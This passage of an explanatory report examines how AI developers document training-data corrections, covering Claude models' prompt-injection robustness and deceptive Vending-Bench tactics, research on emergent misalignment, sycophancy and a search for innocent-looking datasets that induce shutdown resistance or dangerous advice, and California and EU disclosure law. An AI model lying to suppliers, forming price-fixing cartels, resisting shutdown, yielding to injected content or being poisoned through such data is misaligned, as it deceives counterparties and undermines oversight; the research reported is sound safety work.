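The largest decline was in computer use, where the model controls a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. That test has only 14 cases. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in one case against Opus 4.7 and in seven against Opus 4.8.

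Anthropic says in its summary that its safeguards close the gap between the models in practice. This is true of browser use, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded only 0.5% of the time with safeguards. But in computer use, single attempts still succeeded 5.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Opus 4.7, and in coding the rates were 2.1% and 0.4%.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi attributes these declines to dropping the component, writing that a model without training on adversarial agents will naturally be easier to scam. Anthropic doesn't make this claim, but it is reasonable, because a dishonest supplier and a malicious email both try to exploit an agent's trust in what it reads.

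The browser results seem to contradict this, and thezvi had not expected them to differ from the computer-use results. But professional testers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other models, which gave Opus 4.8 an advantage. The attacks' lower success rate against Opus 4.8 is therefore weak evidence that it was more robust.

A stronger reason for doubt is that Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 was less likely than its predecessor to mistake harmless content for an attack. Anthropic considers the new model's balance between robustness and false alarms better. It may have adjusted other training to make the model less likely to treat content as an attack, which would have made it more vulnerable even if the business component had stayed. Retraining Opus 4.8 with only that component restored would show how much of the decline it could prevent.

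### Later Claude models

In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic said it was working on training to improve the model's business skills while keeping it ethical. Results since then have been mixed.

Claude Fable 5 came out less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that some of the old behavior returned. For example, the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet on Vending-Bench 2 it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting. A model can evidently become more deceptive without regaining the lost earnings, so the results do not support a simple trade-off between honesty and profit.

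Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 in an Andon Labs simulation while inventing bids from suppliers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports much greater resistance to prompt injection and calls the model Anthropic's most aligned so far on an automated audit. The card's table of contents lists no section on Vending-Bench.

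Opus 4.7 had shown the same combination of high earnings, resistance to manipulation and deceptive business tactics. Anthropic may have brought back similar training, or a more capable model may be better at all of these things. The card's general statement on training data mentions only broad methods, such as removing duplicates and classifying data, so it does not show which explanation is right. A record of the Opus 4.8 correction would be much more useful if Anthropic updated it to say whether the component had returned.

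### Comparing the two accounts

OpenAI says that faulty behavior usually shows up in an evaluation or a training metric, but that the goblins did not; users and employees noticed them. Since nobody would have thought to test for goblins, people need to be able to add to a record of side effects after a model's release. Anthropic doesn't say who first noticed the dishonesty or whether Andon Labs' earlier reports played a part.

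OpenAI gives much better evidence about the cause than Anthropic, which gives only its conclusion. OpenAI describes the comparisons it made and what it found at each step, so readers can see that the case for a biased reward is fairly strong and the case for re-entry through SFT data is less complete.

Anthropic describes the effects of its correction better than OpenAI does. It acknowledges that removing the component made the model worse at something useful, and its system card contains results for both models on dozens of tests. OpenAI offers no comparable results. However, Anthropic's launch announcement mentions the improvement in honesty but not the dropped component or the lower earnings. To learn about these, customers who wanted to use the model for purchasing or negotiation would have had to find a short passage on page 109 of the system card.

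Outsiders can check a few of OpenAI's claims about behavior. They could count creature words in responses from successive models, but without the missing rates, it is hard to know how many responses they would need. If one response in 10,000 mentioned goblins, they would need about 120,000 responses from each model to distinguish a doubling from chance. They would then expect about 12 mentions from one model and 24 from the other, a difference of roughly two standard deviations.

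OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction about goblins. Users can therefore run the same model with and without the instruction and attribute any difference beyond chance to it. The same comparison isn't possible for the reward or the data filter.

Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 on its own benchmark, repeated the test at a lower effort setting, and found an explanation for part of the loss that Anthropic's account of the removal does not mention. But Andon Labs cannot determine how much of the loss each explanation accounts for, because that would require retraining Opus 4.8, and only Anthropic has the training data and compute to do so. By contrast, outsiders could recalculate the USC/Los Angeles Times poll with different weights after the 2016 election because the pollsters had released the individual answers.

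## Can side effects be traced or predicted from the data?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic published their training data, readers might not be able to trace a behavior to its cause in the data or predict the behavior before training. Experiments on open data suggest that tracing and prediction are both possible for some side effects and very difficult for others.

Several well-known results give reason to doubt that reading the data is enough to predict its side effects. Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Training on outdated names for birds can lead a model to answer as if it were the 19th century, an example of *weird generalization*. In *subliminal learning*, a model with some trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, generates number sequences, and a second model trained on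 them picks up the trait. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier papers with a total of 90 datasets that have effects of this kind.

### Removing the examples blamed for a behavior

One way to trace a behavior is to identify the training examples that seem responsible, remove them, and train again. Rosser and Lee tried this with Olmo 3's public fine-tuning data.

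To save compute, they used a reduced version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They started from the 7-billion-parameter model as it was after midtraining and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of one of Olmo 3's SFT datasets. They also trained only a *LoRA adapter*, which leaves each large matrix W in the model unchanged and adds the product of two narrow ones:

W′ = W + BA

In the rank-64 adapter, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this means training about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

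Rosser and Lee chose seven behaviors that the fine-tuned model showed more often than the midtrained one: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests. They scored each behavior on 100 questions.

They then ranked the training examples by their apparent contribution to each behavior, using four kinds of method. In the simplest, a language model read every example and scored how strongly it might encourage the behavior. The second used a *probe*, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activations on an example for signs of the behavior. The third compared how fine-tuning changed the activations on each example with how it changed them on questions that bring out the behavior. The last, EKFAC, used gradients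 to estimate how much each example influenced the model's answers.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10% of examples and repeated the fine-tuning, then did the same with the top 25%. They compared the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random. This comparison matters because removing any data can weaken a behavior. Targeted removal rarely did better than random removal, except for refusal.

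After Rosser and Lee removed the examples that the probe had flagged for ethical frameworks, the model cited such frameworks much less, but it also scored like the midtrained model on all the other behaviors. This suggests that fine-tuning had largely failed, though the filter would have seemed to work if they had tested only the target behavior.

In the test on feelings, only about 0.2% of the examples (50 out of 25,000) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples did not reduce how often the model produced "your feelings are valid". Rosser and Lee do not report how many of the 50 were among those 2,500, so deleting all 50 might have worked better.

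The test on bold text avoids this uncertainty. Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training examples but kept the examples themselves. The fine-tuned model used bold in as many answers as before.

### A test where tracing worked

The methods might have been bad at finding the right examples. To check, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which they knew the cause of the problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

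| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge found 97% of the risky examples, and removing the examples it picked eliminated the misalignment. Poor methods therefore probably don't fully explain the failures on Olmo's own data. However, this test was much easier, because half of the examples taught the same bad habit and anyone reading them could have recognized it. A method that succeeds here could still miss a few dozen important examples among 25,000.

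The table also shows that the number of bad examples removed does not fully predict how much misalignment falls. The activation method removed fewer bad examples than EKFAC did but reduced misalignment more. Either some examples matter more than others, or the difference came from chance variation between training runs.

### Two explanations for the failures

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviors through weak signals in nearly every example, so the model can still learn them after a quarter of the data is removed. Or the model may have learned the behaviors in midtraining as parts of an assistant-like character, and almost any fine-tuning then brings out that character.

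They favor the second explanation for Olmo 3, whose midtraining data already contained many assistant-style answers. When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, it still leaned liberal and presented both sides. They also tested the midtrained model without fine-tuning but started its reasoning with "Okay,", which made it behave more like the fine-tuned model and, for some behaviors, match it fully.

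It did not do so for bold text, validating feelings, or refusal, so fine-tuning probably contributed to those. The second explanation accounts well for refusal, the one behavior that filtering reduced. Coding problems alone did not increase refusal, but adding the examples flagged for refusal did. The explanation accounts less well for bold text and validating feelings, which fine-tuning strengthened even though removing or editing the most obvious examples had no effect. Weak signals throughout the data may partly explain those two behaviors.

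Rosser and Lee also repeated the removals for two behaviors on a version of Olmo that had not gone through midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. This gives some support to the idea that midtraining had made the behaviors hard to remove. A developer who records only the fine-tuning data could therefore leave out the source of a behavior.

The reduced setup limits how far these results apply to finished assistants. Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer 49% of the time by their own measure, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3 model, so some of the measured changes may reflect only whether the model was acting as an assistant. With 100 questions, the measured rate of a behavior that appears in half of the answers has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage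 over random removal. Full fine-tuning uses far more examples and changes all the parameters, and it may teach some behaviors that this version could only bring out if the model already had them.

### Odd habits and sycophancy

Researchers have traced some odd behaviors of finished models to their training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When someone asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model sometimes denied that he had.

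Murray and colleagues traced the model's denial of true facts to about 250 examples, in a dataset of roughly 11,000, that taught it to challenge false premises. These examples asked questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response was always a denial. The model had apparently learned to deny any claim in that format. Removing the examples made it deny true facts less often, and so did adding similar questions about real inventions. After either correction, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so neither had the obvious side effect of stopping it from challenging false premises.

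This habit was easier to trace than Olmo 3's general manners because it depended on a particular form of question from a small part of the data. The type of behavior can affect the results even when researchers use the same method on similar data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a method for finding harmful examples in *preference data*, which pairs a better response with a worse one. Removing the 30,000 pairs that this method ranked highest reduced one kind of compliance with harmful requests by 63% in Olmo 2.

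In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3's *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, objected to its answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on about 260,000 preference pairs. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs did not lower the rate.

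Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. The preferred responses also agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did.

The main cause was which models had written the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred response came from the large model Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the same test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. A model trained on these pairs alone had a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the trained model learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%.

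They then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. Let s_C be the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred responses and s_R the rate of the one that wrote the rejected responses. The quantity

ln(s_C / s_R)

explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. Still, they give a good reason to record which models wrote the training data, since readers could not have learned this from the text of the examples.

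### Searching for data with surprising side effects

Researchers need many examples to test whether anyone can predict side effects. Ye and colleagues therefore built a system that produces datasets with surprising side effects. It looks for datasets that meet three criteria:

- *Elicitation:* a model shows a chosen behavior more often after training on the dataset.
- *Naturalness:* the dataset looks like ordinary post-training data.
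- *Surprise:* someone reading the dataset would not expect the behavior.

The eight behaviors include resisting shutdown, threatening users, recommending drunk driving, and answering as if it were the 19th century. Each dataset has about 150 prompts with responses, and the system tests each dataset by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters on it.

The first stage searches for candidates in four ways. In one, which resembles evolution, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, the system generates and tests the datasets, and the best descriptions become starting points for new ones. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite ordinary responses. The other two adapt techniques from subliminal learning research.

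In the evolutionary search, the score of a description is

(harmless appearance)^0.8 × (strength of the effect)^0.2

with both quantities between 0 and 1. Appearance counts for much more than strength. A dataset that scores 0.95 for appearance and 0.04 for effect gets 0.50, while a more suspicious one with 0.5 and 0.2 gets only 0.42, despite an effect five times as strong.

A long search can also find datasets that exploit weaknesses in the models that judge them. The second stage therefore scores the candidates again with stronger models not used in the search. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the rate of the chosen behavior enough to enter the collection. Ye and colleagues did not require a minimum score for naturalness or surprise at this stage, so the collection includes some datasets whose effects are fairly easy to guess.

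One of the harder datasets consists of friendly help with cooking and homework. After training on it, the model suggested a night out with a makeshift bar in the back seat of the car and told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that it was fine to drive home. Three auditing models had each read the dataset and chosen a different behavior from the list of eight.

These side effects also appear in models other than the small one used in the search. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets raised the chosen behavior in all five. Among the datasets that all three auditors had missed, 53% did.

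But the effects are often weak and do not always recur. When Ye and colleagues trained the original model again on 540 of the datasets for an expanded collection, only 66% passed the test for their chosen behavior a second time. They had also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data alone raised some of the behaviors above the rate of the untrained model. The first collection did not exclude such cases, so some of its side effects may come from fine-tuning in general. The expanded collection includes a dataset only if its effect is clearly larger than that of random samples of ordinary data of the same size.

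### Can people or models predict the effects?

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviors each would cause. The test used 64 datasets, ranging from easy to hard for the auditing models. Four participants failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions from 21 people.

Most of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviors, so a prediction counted as correct if it named any behavior that the dataset caused. A random guess would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time. If only the intended behavior counted, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time, the researchers 21%, and the model 57%.

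The first set of scores overstates how well both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted side effects. Its rules counted 43 of the 64 datasets as making the trained model resist shutdown more often, so someone who gave that answer every time without reading the data would have scored at least 67%, more than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from this answer, which it usually gave when it did not name the intended behavior. The stricter scores are therefore better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could predict effects from the data, and it still scored far higher than the researchers on them.

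These figures probably understate how well people could predict the effects of ordinary data, because the search favored datasets whose effects seemed hard to foresee. But the test was also easier than a developer's task, because participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was on a list of eight. When Ye and colleagues had a model read the datasets and suggest up to four effects without a list, at least one suggestion fully matched the intended behavior for 19% of the datasets. For another 19%, none of the suggestions matched at all.

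*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to the one a developer faces. Given a model, a dataset and a type of misbehavior, the forecaster estimates the probability that training will meaningfully increase that misbehavior. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, and the answer was yes for about 22% of those in the test set. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, although it could often choose the right effect from a short list.

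Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the task into parts. In their system, a language model rates how strongly the dataset encourages the misbehavior in question and misbehavior in general. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the misbehavior appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it. This raised accuracy to 69.7% on models and datasets that were new to the system.

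They also measured the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the effect occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Giving every question a probability of 22% would score about 0.17, and their system scored 0.134. The improvement is real but too small for a developer to rely on forecasts instead of tests.

Removing examples based on these forecasts usually reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but it did not consistently work better than removing the same number of examples at random. In longer simulated conversations, it had no clear advantage over keeping all the data.

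### Measurements and written predictions

Even complete access to the data would thus leave many side effects unexplained, so developers still need to measure them. The experiments also suggest that a developer who filters out 10% of a dataset should compare the result with removing a random 10%, as well as with removing nothing. For added data, a useful comparison is a model trained with the same amount of ordinary text in its place. Otherwise the record may attribute a side effect to a particular correction when almost any change to the data would have caused it.

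Developers could also write down, before training, which behaviors they expect to change and how likely each change is. A plausible cause is easy to find once the result is known, as Tedeschi acknowledged about his weights for the 2016 poll, but a dated prediction cannot be adjusted to fit the outcome. For example, a developer who plans to filter out creature words might give a 5% chance that accuracy on folklore questions will fall by more than 2 points. If accuracy does fall that far, readers learn that the developer misjudged the filter and have reason to want wider tests. One wrong prediction proves little, but over dozens of corrections readers could calculate a Brier score and judge whether to trust the developer's predictions.

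Such a list would probably not have included the goblins, but it can be extended with little effort by asking a language model to read the data and suggest further effects. In the test without a list, at least one of the model's four suggestions fully or partly matched the intended behavior for 56% of the datasets, even though the search had favored datasets that would mislead a model reading them.

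## What California and EU law require developers to disclose

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in effect since January 2026, requires developers to state whether they modified their training data and why. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of the training data, plus fuller documentation that mostly goes to regulators. Neither jurisdiction explicitly requires developers to publish measurements of the side effects of their changes.

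### What AB 2013 requires

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws, covers generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022 that people in California can use, including free ones. The developer must post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that addresses twelve topics. Several topics concern the data's origin and legal status, such as who owns it, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

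The ninth topic covers data corrections. Developers must state whether there was "any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and what they intended it to achieve for the system.

A complete answer can be very short. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI could probably have written that it removed images to reduce violent and sexual content. That answer would omit the share of images removed, the effect on images of women, and the weights applied to the remaining training images.

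The wording covers some corrections more clearly than others. Filtering clearly modifies a dataset, but reweighting may not, because a developer can scale the loss on some examples without changing the files. When Anthropic left a training component out of Claude Opus 4.8, the omitted data was no longer among the datasets it used, so the summary might not mention it.

Added text falls mainly under the twelfth topic, which requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data. They may also explain its purpose, but they do not have to. The second topic partly fills this gap by requiring developers to describe how their datasets further the system's intended purpose.

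Developers must post documentation before each new release or update that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, including changes from retraining or fine-tuning. A correction with large effects can therefore require new documentation, but the developer doesn't have to describe those effects there.

The statute sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department requested money to monitor compliance. The statute exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to the federal government. It does not exempt small companies or open-weight models.

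### What developers publish

OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, both describe their training data only in general terms. Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups the data for its systems into broad sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A description that covers many systems cannot show that a filter changed between models. For example, OpenAI introduced its filter for creature words too late for GPT-5.5, so its models differ in whether their data was filtered this way, which a reader would want to know.

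xAI describes its own posting as "a high-level, limited disclosure that does not reveal its trade secrets". It names broad groups of data too, such as public internet data and third-party material.

OpenAI published a brief statement about filtering for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both could serve as answers to the ninth topic, although only OpenAI's gives a purpose for the filtering.

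Companies differ widely in how much they disclose overall. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. A high score does not guarantee a useful record of a correction, because the index's indicators on data processing do not cover the correction's measured effects.

### The EU's public summary

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their models. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. All of these developers must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025.

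The summary is meant to help people with a legal interest in the data, especially copyright holders. Most of the template therefore concerns sources, including the websites the developer collected the most content from. The section on data processing has two required entries. Developers must explain how they honor copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining, and describe in general terms how they kept illegal content out of the training data, for example with blocklists or classifiers.

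Many important corrections fall outside both entries. For example, the biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out are legal to publish, and so are stories about misbehaving AIs. A developer can describe filters for such material in an optional entry. The template has no required entry on bias.

In the EU, developers also report the size of their training data, but only in broad ranges. For text, the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. C4 was within that range both before and after its blocklist removed a fifth of the text, so the reported range would have been the same. California also allows general ranges.

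### Documentation for EU regulators

The AI Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation. This can be requested by the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, provides a Model Documentation Form for this. Companies that build products on a model also receive some of this information. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these documentation requirements unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

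The form is much closer than the public summary to a record of data corrections. In it, developers describe how they obtained, selected and processed the data, including how they cleaned and filtered it. They also describe any methods they used to detect unsuitable sources and address identifiable biases in the data. Another entry covers the reasons for key design choices in training.

OpenAI's reweighting of the DALL·E 2 images would belong in the entry on bias. That entry covers what a developer did about bias but not how well it worked, so OpenAI could describe its weights without reporting that they had nearly eliminated the change in the frequency of "woman". The Act entitles companies that build on a model to information about data curation, but it doesn't list measures against bias as part of that information. A company choosing a model to screen job applications would have to ask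 about those measures separately.

The Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to models that pose systemic risk, lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure. Developers who sign the chapter report their safety measures and the limitations of those measures to the AI Office. This reporting comes closer to covering side effects than anything else in these texts, but a developer could describe a filter's limitations without testing a model trained without it. The developer also might not consider a loss of ordinary biology knowledge a limitation of a safety measure.

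Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and further information, evaluate models itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could use its power to demand further information to request results from comparison runs when it needs them to assess compliance, but it could not obtain results that the developer never produced.

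### Comparison with a fuller requirement

The table compares the documents with a requirement to disclose a correction's method, purpose, amount and drawbacks, including side effects and any loss of ability.

| | AB 2013 summary | EU public summary | EU Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Everyone | Everyone | Regulators on request; companies building on the model see part |
| Method | Only whether the developer modified the data | General description, for illegal content and copyright opt-outs | General description of selection, processing and measures against bias |
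| Purpose | Required | Clear from the two required entries | Reasons for key design choices |
| Amount | Number of data points, in general ranges | Total size, in broad ranges | Total size, but not the amount each correction changed |
| Cost | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The laws thus cover a correction's purpose and method best, and its amount and side effects least. AAPOR's rules for pollsters have a similar weakness, since they require a detailed account of the weights but not the design effect. If the pollster releases the weights, a reader can at least estimate the loss of precision, but no formula gives a filter's side effects from its description.

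It is reasonable for the law not to require full comparison runs, because they are expensive. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs, and the largest commercial models cost far more to train. But expense doesn't explain why developers are allowed to withhold the amount of data a filter removed, which they can count without training anything, or the results of comparisons they have already made.

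### xAI's trade-secret argument

A developer might also want to withhold these figures because competitors could use them. xAI made this argument when it sued California on December 29, 2025. The next month, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI set out its objections and asked a federal court to block enforcement of AB 2013 against it while the case continued.

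Information is a trade secret under California law if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in how it cleans and refines them. It argues that its cleaning methods are valuable because they reveal which data it believes improves its models most. It says it protects this information by using confidentiality agreements and giving employees access only to the datasets they need.

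The US Constitution prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. A trade secret loses its value once it is public, so xAI argues that forcing it to publish its trade secrets amounts to taking its property. xAI also says it could not have expected to lose the secrecy of its data, because it began developing its models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. This second argument is weaker for corrections a developer makes now, knowing about the law.

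The argument against disclosure is most convincing for exact data mixtures. Chen and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to find good proportions for a simulated project, and a competitor could copy the published result for free. However, AB 2013 does not require developers to publish proportions. xAI objects to disclosing data cleaning only if the law requires more than a "yes" or "no". The law does require slightly more, because a developer that answers yes must also give the purpose. But xAI wrote in its own motion that engineers clean data to remove duplicate or incomplete entries, and a similar sentence might satisfy the requirement without revealing anything valuable.

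Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he allowed the case to continue but found the trade-secret claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Popular AI reports that California argues on appeal that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

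A law that required developers to disclose the amounts and side effects of their corrections would make the trade-secret problem worse, but more so for some figures than others. A competitor could copy filter thresholds and mixture shares. The share of images that OpenAI's filters removed, or the resulting drop in captions mentioning women, would be little help in rebuilding the filters. Measured effects can still have commercial value, though. If a developer reported that an inexpensive correction had greatly improved its model, competitors would know it was worth trying.

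One solution is to let developers redact real secrets. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53, another California AI law, permits this, while AB 2013 explicitly requires public disclosure. The institute thinks redaction reduces the risk of successful trade-secret claims, but acknowledges that it may undermine some of the purpose of transparency. Regulators could limit that problem by inspecting the redacted figures, as the EU's system of confidential documentation allows. Redaction would also help with hazardous biology, where developers keep information secret for security rather than competitive reasons.

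### xAI's compelled-speech argument

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome depends heavily on which legal test the courts apply. Under *strict scrutiny*, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and fits it closely. *Intermediate scrutiny*, which courts use for many rules on commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a law no more extensive than necessary.

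xAI wants strict scrutiny because the law dictates what it must publish. It cites a Ninth Circuit decision that applied this test to a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation policies. It also argues that the law favors some viewpoints over others, since it exempts security, aviation and defense systems, and that California is using disclosure to put pressure on what AI models say. The legislative history describes the disclosures as a way to help identify and reduce bias.

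The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use, and he found nothing in the statute that regulates models' outputs. He decided that intermediate scrutiny fit the precedents better than a more lenient test for factual disclosures, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under intermediate scrutiny.

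Much of the dispute is about whether dataset summaries help consumers. xAI says that consumers care how a model performs, and that tests of its outputs inform them far better than a list of its training data. It publishes such tests in its model cards, including one for political bias. Bernal replied that before relying on a model in medicine or science, someone might reasonably want to know whether its developer had used data from those fields.

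Both points have some merit. A summary might list medical text as training data without mentioning that a filter had removed much of it, as C4's blocklist did with some medical pages. Most customers would find a good medical test more useful than such a summary. But output tests alone cannot show which correction caused a weakness, and researchers and regulators need to know that to prevent the same problem in other models. Disclosing measured side effects would help customers as well as researchers and regulators, so xAI's argument about usefulness is a better objection to what the law now requires than to disclosure in general.

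The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports California in the appeal, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best protection against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Without transparency about training data, it says, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have done this. Disclosures under AB 2013 could show that a developer had filtered data for this reason, but not whether the filter worked.

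A requirement to report side effects could face its own First Amendment challenge. The percentage of documents a filter removed is a plain fact, but whether a model became more politically biased depends on how one defines bias. A company could object to publishing a judgment based on the state's definition. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring developers to report results on tests they had already chosen and run, and describe each test.

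### Vague terms and the current appeal

xAI's remaining claim is that the law is too vague to follow. It says a developer cannot know whether a "high-level summary" should run to 100 words or 100 pages, and that the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point". In The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts, Bernal responds that a precise list of topics follows the phrase, and that xAI seems to have no trouble using the word "dataset" itself.

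Bernal left open whether the summary must cover only data used to *train* a system or all data used in its *development*. The statute uses both terms, and xAI says the second covers much more data. If "development" includes material that a developer collected and then discarded, the summary might have to cover filtered-out data. Under the narrower meaning, it would cover only the data that remained. Bernal said that answering this would require more evidence about the legislature's intent and how the industry uses the terms.

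The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, since the twelve topics are only a minimum. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the duty to disclose remained in effect.

The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement against xAI temporarily. The district court has paused its proceedings during the appeal and has not decided the constitutional claims. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also affect SB 53 and other transparency laws. A narrower ruling, for example on trade secrets, might still let California require the same summary with a procedure for redaction.

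## A record for data corrections, built on the survey model

Neither California nor the EU prescribes how to document a data correction, so a developer who wants to publish a useful record needs another pattern. The disclosure rules for weighted surveys work well for describing what a developer did to the data. They are less helpful for describing the effects, because a trained model differs from a weighted average in several important ways.

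### What carries over from surveys

Pollsters who follow AAPOR's rules name the variables they weight by, describe each step of the calculation and give the source of their population figures. Developers can document data corrections the same way. When OpenAI reweighted the DALL·E 2 images, it aimed to match the balance of the unfiltered dataset. The Olmo 3 developers chose their mixture to maximize the average score on a set of tests. Readers need to know the target because a correction can meet one of these targets and miss the other.

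The target also determines how to evaluate the result. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained to predict diabetes from a US health survey that deliberately includes extra older people and minorities. Only one model used the survey weights in its loss. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it. Both models scored 0.782 on the people in the sample, which is a valid evaluation for that group. When the evaluation was weighted to be valid for the US population instead, the model trained with the weights scored 0.830 and the other 0.809, although the margins of error overlapped.

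Survey software can also report the drawback of weighting alongside its benefit. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, describe a program from Meta that compares a sample with its target population, calculates weights, and reports both the remaining imbalance and how much the weights increase variance. AAPOR does not require this, but it is the survey practice most worth copying. For C4's blocklist, it would have meant publishing any drop in toxic output alongside any loss of medical knowledge.

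A developer should also report the largest weight and how much text has it. An average of 1.2 copies per document could mean that the developer added one extra copy of a fifth of the documents, or 20 extra copies of 1% of them. If a developer did not make a particular kind of correction, they should state that in the record, as AAPOR requires of pollsters who do not weight their data.

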